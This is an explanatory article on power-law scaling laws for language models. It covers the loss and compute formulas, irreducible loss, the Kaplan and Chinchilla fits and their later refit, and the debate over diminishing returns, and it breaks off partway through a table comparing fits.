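# Power-law diminishing returns in AI scaling: why equal gains require multiplying inputs

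## Compute, loss and the power law that links them

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between the resources used to train an AI model and the errors the trained model makes. For large language models, the systems that write text in chatbots and coding assistants, the relation is close to a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If ten times the computing power cuts the error by 10%, each further 10% cut in the remaining error requires ten times as much computing power again. AI developers use these laws to choose a model's size before they train it, and forecasters use them to guess how much AI can improve with current methods.

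### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them by running text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

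C can be estimated from the other two by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, get the six by counting operations per token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The count omits some operations, such as attention, by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically used less than 10% of the total compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026) still applies the rule to a long list of recent open models. For "mixture-of-experts" models,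 which send each token through only part of the network, it counts only the parameters active for a given token as N.

Meta's Llama 3 is a convenient example because Meta published all three figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying six by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. A machine doing a million billion operations every second would need about 1,200 years for that. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text. It excludes later stages of training and inference compute, which is the compute used to run the finished model.

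### What the loss measures

A model's only task in pre-training is to predict the next token. Given the preceding text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for the models of Kaplan and colleagues, at about 1.4 tokens per English word). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The average penalty over a lot of text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats (from "natural logarithm").

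Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at the next. The penalties are −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats and −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.04 nats. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 both times would have a loss of zero. A probability near zero would produce a very large penalty, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

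The loss can also be converted back into a probability. Here e^(−1.04) is about 0.35, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.25, and in that sense the typical probability the model assigned to the right word. Because the loss is logarithmic, lowering it by 0.1 nats raises this typical probability by about 10.5%, wherever the loss started.

### Why some of the loss never goes away

Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. Suppose a sentence begins "She filled the kettle and made some", and half of all writers continue with "tea" and half with "coffee". The best a model can do is assign each word a probability of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69 nats at that word. A model that assigns 0.9 to "tea" and 0.1 to "coffee" has a loss of 0.11 when the word is "tea" and 2.30 when it is "coffee", an average of 1.20. Of that 1.20, 0.69 comes from the unpredictability of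 the text, and the other 0.51 is the model's own error, which better training could remove.

The same split holds exactly for any model and any text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states it as an identity in which the loss equals the entropy of the next token given what came before, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The entropy depends only on the task, so larger models and more data shrink only the divergence. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss.

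The floor is a property of the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also stresses, and it differs from one kind of text to another. Giving the model more of the preceding text can also lower the floor, because extra context never makes the next token harder to predict on average.

Researchers have no reference value for the floor, so they estimate it as whatever constant makes a curve fit their measured losses. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models then available. A fitted floor may also appear where theory gives no reason for one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this for networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it. A large enough network could rebuild its input perfectly, so the floor ought to be zero, yet the curves fitted substantially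 worse without one, and the researchers did not fully understand why. It seems safest to treat the irreducible loss in any published law as an estimate that depends on the fit, and to equate it with the true entropy of language only under further assumptions.

### The two forms of the law

The simplest form has no floor at all:

L = aC^(−α)

In the power law L = aC^(−α), L is the loss, C is compute, a is a constant that depends on the units and the text, and α is the exponent. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−α), whatever the starting compute. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an even smaller exponent for compute.

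Since language has a floor, this form cannot hold for ever. The second form puts the floor in:

L = E + aC^(−κ)

E is the irreducible loss, and the power law now describes only the reducible part. The table shows both forms starting from a loss of 3 nats. The exponents and E are invented round numbers.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Loss with no floor, α = 0.1 | Loss with a floor of 1.5, κ = 0.1 |
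|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 2.10 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 21% if there is no floor. With the floor, only the reducible part shrinks by 21%, so the total loss falls by 10% the first time and by 7% the fourth. Measured in nats, the gains shrink in both columns, even though each one requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

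The two exponents have different letters because they are not interchangeable. In the second form, the total loss behaves at any point like a pure power law whose exponent is κ times the reducible share of the loss. At the start of the table that share is one half, so the apparent exponent is 0.05 rather than 0.1. Two research groups could therefore measure the same models and publish exponents that differ by a factor of two because one of them subtracted a floor first. Comparing exponents across papers requires knowing which form each paper used.

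A more detailed version treats parameters and data separately. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where α and β now belong to parameters and data. The second term is the price of having a finite model, and the third is the price of training it for a finite time on a finite sample of text. If a developer holds N fixed and pours in data, the third term shrinks towards nothing and the second stays put as a kind of extra floor. For the best result both have to grow. Minimising this loss for a given budget of 6ND makes N and D each rise as a power of C, and substituting those powers back in makes both terms fall as C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β). That recovers the one-variable law with a floor. It also shows why the exponent for compute is smaller than either of the other two: one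 budget has to pay for a larger model and for more data at once. If α and β were both 0.3, κ would be 0.15.

The power law in C therefore applies to compute budgets that are divided well between model size and data. A badly divided budget gives a higher loss than the curve predicts.

### How to read the charts

Charts of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, because the inputs cover too wide a range to fit on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100.

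A pure power law is a straight line on a log-log chart, where both axes are logarithmic. Taking logarithms of L = aC^(−α) gives log L = log a − α log C, so the slope is −α. For two points a factor of ten apart in compute, α is the base-10 logarithm of the higher loss divided by the lower. In the middle column of the table, that is log(3.00/2.38), or 0.1.

The line is straight, but readers can easily mistake it for steady progress from equal additions of compute. The compute trend of Kaplan and colleagues spans eight orders of magnitude. A log axis shows these as eight steps of equal width, although the last step covers 90% of the whole range of compute. On an ordinary axis, the same line would fall steeply at the far left and then run almost flat across the rest of the page.

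The vertical axis can also mislead. A power law with a floor curves on a log-log chart, so researchers often subtract the floor and plot only the reducible loss, which gives a straight line. Henighan and colleagues do this for most of their data. Their fit for 8-by-8-pixel images has a floor of 3.13 nats per token and an exponent of 0.19. In that fit, raising compute from one petaflop/s-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) to ten cuts the reducible loss by 35%, but the total loss falls only from about 3.16 to 3.15. Henighan and colleagues argue that such a small gain can be worth having, but the straight line does not show whether it is.

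Other charts, including many that plot test scores against compute or data, have a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one. A straight line on such a chart means logarithmic returns, where multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. If a model scores 40% on a test and gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute, the line stays straight, but reaching 80% takes 10,000 times the original compute. Nine tenths of that compute is added between 70% and 80%.

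### Where the finding came from

Statisticians had long expected learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples, to follow power laws, mostly with exponents of 0.5 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested this on neural networks. They divided large training sets into nested subsets, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model at each size, and measured its error on examples held back from training. They did this for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were far smaller than theory had predicted. For language models, the exponents were between 0.06 and 0.09, and the researchers concluded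 that significant improvement would require significantly more data.

They also described three stages of a learning curve. With very little data, a model can only guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law, until the curve flattens near the irreducible error. None of their real applications had reached that last stage.

Three years later Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added compute and model size to the analysis. They worked mainly with the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and Llama 3, and varied its size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and its training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed a power law in N, in D and in C, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, but noted that it must eventually do so because language has non-zero entropy. They also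 stated that power laws mean diminishing returns.

They had found a regularity in measurements, but admitted they had no solid theoretical understanding of it, so they could not tell when to trust it outside the range they had tested. Theories have followed, but the caution still applies. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what models do without fully explaining what causes it.

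Developers have nonetheless spent large sums on extrapolating the power law. The biggest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times as much compute to train as the biggest Llama 2. If the power law holds and training methods stay the same, cutting the reducible loss by the same proportion again would take another 50-fold increase, to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. The next such cut would take nearly 10^29 FLOP.

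## How a power law differs from other diminishing returns

Most production has diminishing returns, but few kinds become fifty times as expensive at every step. A farmer who keeps adding fertiliser to one field gets less extra wheat from each sack, but the cost of each extra tonne rises far more gently. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product. According to Auburn University's glossary entry *Diminishing returns, law of*, marginal product eventually shrinks as a producer adds more of one input to a fixed amount of another.

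Kaplan and colleagues use "diminishing returns" in the strict sense, for a developer who raises either parameters or data and holds the other fixed. To avoid this, a developer who makes a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data. The power law in compute assumes that the developer has already balanced the two, and returns still diminish. Economists would call this decreasing returns to scale, because it persists when every input grows.

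In looser use, returns diminish whenever each added unit of input yields less than the last. That description fits curves with very different costs.

### Sorting curves by the multiple each step needs

One way to tell the curves apart is to ask by what multiple the input must grow for each further equal step.

Suppose output is the square root of input. An output of 1 takes 1 unit of input, 2 takes 4, 3 takes 9 and 4 takes 16. Each step needs more additional units than the one before (3, then 5, then 7), so returns diminish. But the factor by which input must grow shrinks with each step (4, then 2.25, then 1.78). Going from an output of 10 to 11 takes only 21% more input.

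If output is the base-10 logarithm of input, every step needs ten times the input, and the multiple never changes.

When loss follows a shallow power law that falls towards zero, each equal cut in loss takes a larger multiple of the input than the last. With an exponent of 0.05, about what Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, loss L is proportional to C^(−0.05), so compute C is proportional to L^(−20). Going from a loss of 3.0 to 2.9 takes (3.0/2.9)^20, or 1.97, times the compute. Going from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.79 times, and from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 8.23 times. The multiple rises because 0.1 nats is a larger share of a smaller loss (3.3% of 3.0, 5% of 2.0 and 10% of 1.0).

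An irreducible loss E, a floor that no amount of compute can get below, makes the multiples rise faster. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) solves the law with this floor for the compute needed to reach a target loss L, which grows as (L − E)^(−1/κ). With an invented floor of 1.5 and a κ of 0.1, the step from 3.0 to 2.9 takes 1.99 times the compute, almost the same as before, while the step from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 9.31 times.

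Exponential decay needs far less input than a power law, because equal additions of input each halve the error. Zhao gives the example of a model that makes several independent attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. When p is one half, every extra attempt halves the chance of total failure, and ten attempts bring it below one in a thousand. Returns still diminish, since the tenth attempt removes much less risk than the first, but a power law with an exponent of 0.05 would need 10^60 times the compute to cut the error a thousandfold. Zhao warns that the formula assumes independent attempts and a perfect way to recognise a right answer, so real systems usually improve more slowly.

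Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast for training data in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They write that under a power law, cutting a model's error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as many examples, while under exponential decay, a few carefully chosen examples could be enough. The tenfold figure implies an exponent of about 0.18. At that exponent, reaching 1% error would take about 51 times as many examples as reaching 2%.

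| Curve | Equal step | Multiple of input for three such steps | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Output up by 1, from 1, 2 and 3 | 4; 2.25; 1.78 | Falls towards 1 |
| Base-10 logarithm | Output up by 1, from 1, 2 and 3 | 10; 10; 10 | Constant |
| Power law, α = 0.05 | Loss down by 0.1, from 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.97; 2.79; 8.23 | Rises |
| Power law with a floor of 1.5, κ = 0.1 | Loss down by 0.1, from 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.99; 9.31; impossible | Rises without limit near the floor |
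| Power law, α = 0.05 | Loss halved, three times running | 1,048,576 each time | Constant |
| Exponential decay | Error halved, from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of its starting value | 2; 1.5; 1.33 | Falls towards 1 |

The two rows for the same power law show that the trend depends partly on what counts as a step. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so accuracy rises as the 1/20th power of compute. On that measure, going from 1 to 2 multiplies compute by about a million, from 2 to 3 by 3,325, and from 3 to 4 by 315. The multiples now fall, as they do for a square root, although the models and their compute are the same. The rising multiples in the table are therefore partly a result of counting steps in nats. Halving the loss is the same as doubling the accuracy, so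 it takes about a million times as much compute on either scale.

### Equal proportions cost equal multiples

That agreement follows from the form of the law. Write the law at two levels of compute, C₁ and C₂:

L₁ = aC₁^(−α) and L₂ = aC₂^(−α)

Dividing one by the other cancels the constant a and leaves L₁/L₂ = (C₂/C₁)^α. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

C₂/C₁ = (L₁/L₂)^(1/α)

The right-hand side contains only the ratio of the two losses, so halving the loss requires 2^(1/α) times the compute from any starting point. A 10% cut requires (1/0.9)^(1/α) times the compute, which is 8.2 times when α is 0.05. Lu calls the relation a "ratio law" for this reason. It gives the change in loss for a relative change in compute, but does not specify the level of ability at any particular compute budget.

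The input multiple needed to halve the loss is 2^(1/α), so small changes in α have a large effect on it. Doubling α from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the multiple from 1,048,576 to its square root, 1,024. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.048 raises it from about 1.05 million to 1.87 million, though the two slopes would be hard to tell apart on a chart.

*The Race to Efficiency* (2025) calculates that a smaller cut in loss, from a baseline set at 1.0 to 0.68, would take about 3,000 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.048. If training methods and hardware stayed as they were, getting there within a year would take around 300 million processors, and getting there on the original hardware would take 3,000 years.

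Under this rule, another cut of the same proportion, from 0.68 to 0.46, requires another 3,000-fold increase in compute, to nine million times the original amount. Another cut of the same absolute size, from 0.68 to 0.36, requires about 540,000 times the compute used to reach 0.68.

For a law with a floor, the same rule holds for the reducible loss, with κ in place of α.

### What one more unit of compute buys

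Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in output for a 1% change in input. Elasticity is the slope of the curve on a log-log chart, and only a pure power law has the same elasticity everywhere. If α is 0.05, 1% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05%, whether the model is tiny or huge. The elasticity of a logarithm falls as output grows, because each multiplication of the input adds a fixed gain, which is a shrinking share of the total. The elasticity of a power law with a floor also falls.

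When several inputs grow together, economists add up their elasticities. If the sum is below one, output grows proportionally less than the inputs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this test to computer-vision systems, where more complex tasks require more data, compute and parameters. Nearly all of the small and medium-sized systems had a sum below one. The exception was a small system that sorted images into 1,000 classes, and its sum fell below one at medium scale. The sum fell more slowly for harder tasks. Because these elasticities change with scale, the systems' performance does not follow a single pure power law, but they reach diminishing returns early.

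Constant elasticity may sound as though returns do not diminish at all. They do, because 1% of a large budget is a lot more compute than 1% of a small one. Differentiating the power law gives the yield of one extra unit of compute:

−dL/dC = αL/C = αaC^(−(1+α))

When α is 0.05, the yield falls as C^(−1.05), only slightly faster than 1/C. If one more day of running a data centre would lower a model's loss by 0.01 nats, the same extra day would lower the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute by about 0.0009 nats, or 11.2 times less. With a hundred times the compute, the reduction would be about 0.00008 nats. A logarithm behaves almost the same way, since its yield falls exactly as 1/C. The yield of a square root falls only 3.2-fold when the input grows tenfold.

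### Why people call the returns logarithmic

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Many people describe scaling this way, and a logarithm is a good approximation of a shallow power law over a limited range.

Set the starting compute and the starting loss to 1, so that C is the multiple of the original compute. Any power can be rewritten as an exponential:

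C^(−α) = exp(−α ln C) = 1 − α ln C + (α ln C)²/2 − …

When α ln C is small, the squared and later terms in the expansion of C^(−α) are even smaller. Dropping them leaves 1 − α ln C, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A small exponent keeps α ln C small even when C is large. With α = 0.05 and 100 times the compute, α ln C is 0.23, and the approximation gives 0.770 of the original loss, close to the exact 0.794. With α = 0.5, the approximation would give −1.3 for the same increase in compute, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative.

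| Multiple of compute | Exact loss, α = 0.05 | Logarithmic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.398 | 0.079 |

Under the power law, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 0.109 and the second by 0.097. Over one or two such steps, a developer would have trouble telling the power law from a logarithm. Over longer ranges the curves separate, with the logarithm always predicting a lower loss. At about 485 million times the original compute, the logarithm reaches a loss of zero, while the power law still leaves 37% of the original loss. Forecasters who treat loss as logarithmic in compute should therefore refit the line as they go and not extend it across the eight orders of magnitude that scaling charts often cover.

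So the claim that equal gains need the same multiple of compute is exact when "equal" means the same percentage reduction in loss, and approximate when it means the same number of nats. Altman's essay doesn't give a unit for intelligence, so we can't use either meaning to confirm or refute his sentence. His sentence would be exactly right for a pure power law if intelligence meant the negative logarithm of the loss, because that quantity rises by a fixed amount each time the loss falls by the same percentage.

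### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the resources needed grow as the goal becomes more demanding. The growth is polynomial if the resources rise as a fixed power of the goal, such as its square or cube. It is exponential if each fixed addition to the goal multiplies the resources needed. Computer scientists often use this distinction to separate, roughly, tractable problems (polynomial) from intractable ones (exponential).

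If performance y grows logarithmically with compute C, so that y = b ln C, then the compute needed grows exponentially with performance, as C = e^(y/b). Under a power law, it grows polynomially. Forethought inverts the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues to get C = ka^20, where a is accuracy (the reciprocal of the loss) and k is a constant. The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. As Forethought points out, the powers in computer science are rarely higher than 3, and few people would call a problem tractable if the compute it required rose as the 20th power of the goal.

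Whether a process is called polynomial or exponential can matter little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one process follows the 20th-power law, another needs ten times as much input for each extra unit of accuracy, and both start at an accuracy of 1. To reach an accuracy of 2, the polynomial process needs about a million times its starting input, and the exponential one needs ten times. To reach 16, the polynomial process needs about 10^24 times its starting input, and the exponential one needs 10^15 times. The exponential process needs more only once accuracy reaches about 31. At that point, a language model that began with a loss of 3 nats would have a loss of about 0.1, which the unpredictability of text probably rules out.

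Whether the growth in compute is called exponential or polynomial also depends on how progress is measured. Halving the loss n times multiplies the required compute by 2^(n/α), which is exponential in n. Under the same law, compute is polynomial in the reciprocal of the loss.

Forethought notes that the compute curve of Hoffmann and colleagues bends on log-log axes, so the compute needed to raise accuracy grows faster than any power law would imply. An irreducible loss E is enough to produce such a bend, and it keeps accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of loss, from rising above 1/E no matter how much compute a developer uses. If accuracy instead means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the required compute again grows polynomially with accuracy, with exponent 1/κ. In practice, the factor by which compute must increase for a stated improvement is more informative than a label such as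 "polynomial".

### Two meanings of "hitting diminishing returns"

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, quoted a Bloomberg report that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their expensive new models. Sumner, who had expected something like this, compared a language model to a person who absorbs ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. He suspected that the person would not know even twice as much economics after reading 11 times as many books. If knowledge followed a power law in the number of books, his guess would imply an exponent below 0.29. With an exponent of 0.5, a square root, the person's knowledge would more than triple.

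In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern takes the phrase to mean results worse than the known power law predicts. Replying to Sumner in the comments, Gwern said that people who built language models had long since measured how fast returns shrank and used those measurements in their designs. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. On this reading, the rumours mattered only because they suggested that returns had fallen below what developers had planned for.

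Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Ten times the compute should bring the loss to 1.78. A developer who measures that loss has diminishing returns in the economist's sense, but the result isn't bad news. If the loss is 1.90 instead, the developer has used ten times the compute for an improvement that should have taken only 2.79 times, and needs to find out why.

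Writers often call the first of these cases a "wall." *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and finds that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. The largest models still cluster along the fitted trend, so the "wall" in the title is the curve itself. Some of the flattening comes from the test, since no score can exceed 100%.

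Gwern listed several possible explanations for the 2024 rumours that new models had disappointed. Training might have gone wrong, or a model might have learned to predict text less well than the scaling law implied. Either would be a real shortfall. But the developer might also have used only about ten times the compute of the previous model, when earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. The law would then imply only a modest gain. Or the model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on tests or seem no more useful to customers. The scaling law for loss would then have held, and the problem would be the link between loss and usefulness.

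An apparent shortfall can also come from extrapolating the wrong curve. At a loss of 3.0, the earlier law with a floor of 1.5 and a κ of 0.1 has the same slope on a log-log chart as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05. After ten times the compute, the loss is 2.69 under the law with a floor and 2.67 under the pure power law, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After 10,000 times the compute, the losses are 2.10 and 1.89. A forecaster who had fitted the pure power law to the early models would conclude that scaling had broken down, even though the law with a floor had held.

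## What the measured laws say one step costs

The two best-known measurements of language-model scaling also differ in whether they include a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law with a floor in 2022. Halving a model's error takes about a million times the compute under the first law and about 49 times under a corrected version of the second. Much of that gap arises because "error" means total loss in the first calculation and reducible loss in the second.

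### Halving the total loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained on text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. To measure the effect of model size, they trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters until the models had almost stopped improving. For data, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and ended each run when its loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. Most runs had processed the same number of tokens between updates, which wasted some compute, so they corrected for this before fitting the exponent.

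| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Multiple of input that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,100 |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 1,048,576 |

The compute figure is 2^(1/0.05), or twenty doublings.

Without the correction for wasted compute, the exponent is 0.057 and the multiple drops to about 190,000. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the exponent from their fits for model size and training time, which gave 0.054 and a multiple of about 375,000. The figure of a million is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and probably slightly high.

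One such halving lies within their measurements. The fitted law gives a loss of about 6 nats at 8.6 × 10^12 FLOP and about 3 nats at 8.6 × 10^18. The next halving would bring the loss to 1.5 nats at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but Kaplan and colleagues had reason to doubt it. Under their recipe for using compute efficiently, the amount of data grows slowly, roughly as C^0.26. Their law for data then allows the loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03), while their law for compute has it falling as C^(−0.05). The two laws can't both hold beyond the point where their predictions cross, at roughly 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7 nats. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 nats might be close to the entropy of language, in which case no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.5.

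### The 2022 law and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues trained larger models, up to 16 billion parameters, and matched the training schedule to the length of each run. A schedule usually makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every model. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than a short run with its own schedule would reach, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Correcting this led Hoffmann and colleagues to different advice. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by about 3.2 times.

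They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and it beat Gopher on most tasks. Their formula, as printed, was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and did not have the original measurements. They recovered 245 of them from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour, to within about 0.01 nats. Five runs had used very little data for the size of the model, and the formula could not match their high losses. Leaving those out, the researchers fitted the same formula to the other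 240 points:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two mistakes explain most of the trouble with the original. One was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is a huge number, this small change makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

The other mistake was in the fitting. A fitting program adjusts the five constants step by step and stops when further steps hardly improve the match. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the mismatch over their runs instead of adding it up, so each measured improvement was hundreds of times smaller and the program stopped too soon. They have since confirmed the mistake.

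The published numbers had already given reason to doubt the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that so narrow a range would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably did fewer than 500. The original formula also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used and the original paper's two other methods supported.

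### One exponent for compute

At the best split of a budget, making the model 1% larger and cutting its data by 1% leaves the loss almost unchanged, which requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink with the combined exponent for compute. With the refit's values, that exponent is

κ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.3478 × 0.3658)/0.7136 ≈ 0.178

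Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute, or about 49 times, from any starting point. These factors multiply, so three halvings, which leave an eighth of the reducible loss, take about 116,000 times the compute.

### A hundred times Chinchilla's compute

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The last two terms add up to a reducible loss of 0.157 nats, 8% of the total. Their ratio is close to what the best split requires, so the one-variable law applies. A hundred times the compute means roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

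| Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Total loss | Fall in total loss | Reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | | 0.157 | |
| 10 | 1.921 | 2.7% | 0.104 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.886 | 4.4% | 0.069 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 6.4% | 0.030 | 81% |

The hundredfold increase cuts the total loss by about 4% and the reducible loss by 56%. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 would predict a 21% cut in the total, to 1.57 nats, well below the refit's floor. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and tokens, but it shows how wrong the 2020 law's predictions could be when extended this far.

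### Testing Toby Ord's two claims

In an essay on the scaling paradox published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses both laws to argue that AI scales inefficiently. He concludes from the 2020 chart that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, takes a million times the compute, which is right as a description of that curve.

If the loss has a floor, however, the compute needed to halve the total loss depends on the starting loss. Under the refit, going from 5 nats to 2.5 takes about 5,600 times the compute, and going from 4 to 2 takes about 1.1 million times. From 3.63 nats or lower, halving the loss is impossible because the target is at or below the floor. Ord's figure of a million is therefore too high for a weak model and far too low for a good one, and it doesn't apply to the reducible loss.

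A floor also bends the curve, so the bend in the 2022 curve does not by itself establish his other claim, that scaling is worse than a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one experiment at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Across that range, the refit's slope for total loss drops from 0.071 to 0.032, while κ stays at 0.178. Anyone looking only at total loss would conclude that proportional returns had more than halved, even though the reducible loss followed a perfect power law.

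Ord's reading holds for the reducible loss too only if the curve still bends after subtracting the floor. There is little sign of this in the 240 points, since the refit's errors cluster tightly around zero. But the floor is itself a fitted constant, and a curve that bends for another reason could appear to have one, so the bend is weak evidence for either side.

Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a second bend, in which the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict. A floor on the loss can't explain this bend, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which model has the lowest one. This suggests that the formula is missing something.

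### Total or reducible loss

Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, but they gave a good argument for subtracting one. They imagined adding random tokens to the text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse. If this noise added 1.8 nats, the hundredfold step from Chinchilla would cut the total loss by 2.3% instead of 4.4%, but it would still cut the reducible loss by 56%. The percentage cut in total loss therefore depends partly on how unpredictable the text is, which has nothing to do with the model's quality.

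Percentage cuts in reducible loss can make a model's improvement look larger than it is, though. The first hundredfold increase beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.088 nats and the second by only 0.039, yet each cuts the reducible loss by 56%.

The choice between total and reducible loss matters most when a forecaster describes the next large training run, which could be called a 4% improvement or the removal of more than half of the remaining error. Which description is more useful depends on how loss relates to ability. One comparison suggests small differences in total loss can matter. Under the refit, Gopher's total loss is only 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's, while its reducible loss is 16% higher. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Some of that gap may come from other changes, such as Chinchilla's better optimiser, the procedure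 that adjusts the parameters.

### How uncertain the constants are

Besiroglu and colleagues also fitted the formula with the five excluded runs put back. The table compares that fit with the other two and uses unrounded exponents for the original. The last column assumes that parameters and data both increase tenfold.

| Fit | Floor | κ | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Predicted loss at 100 times the compute |
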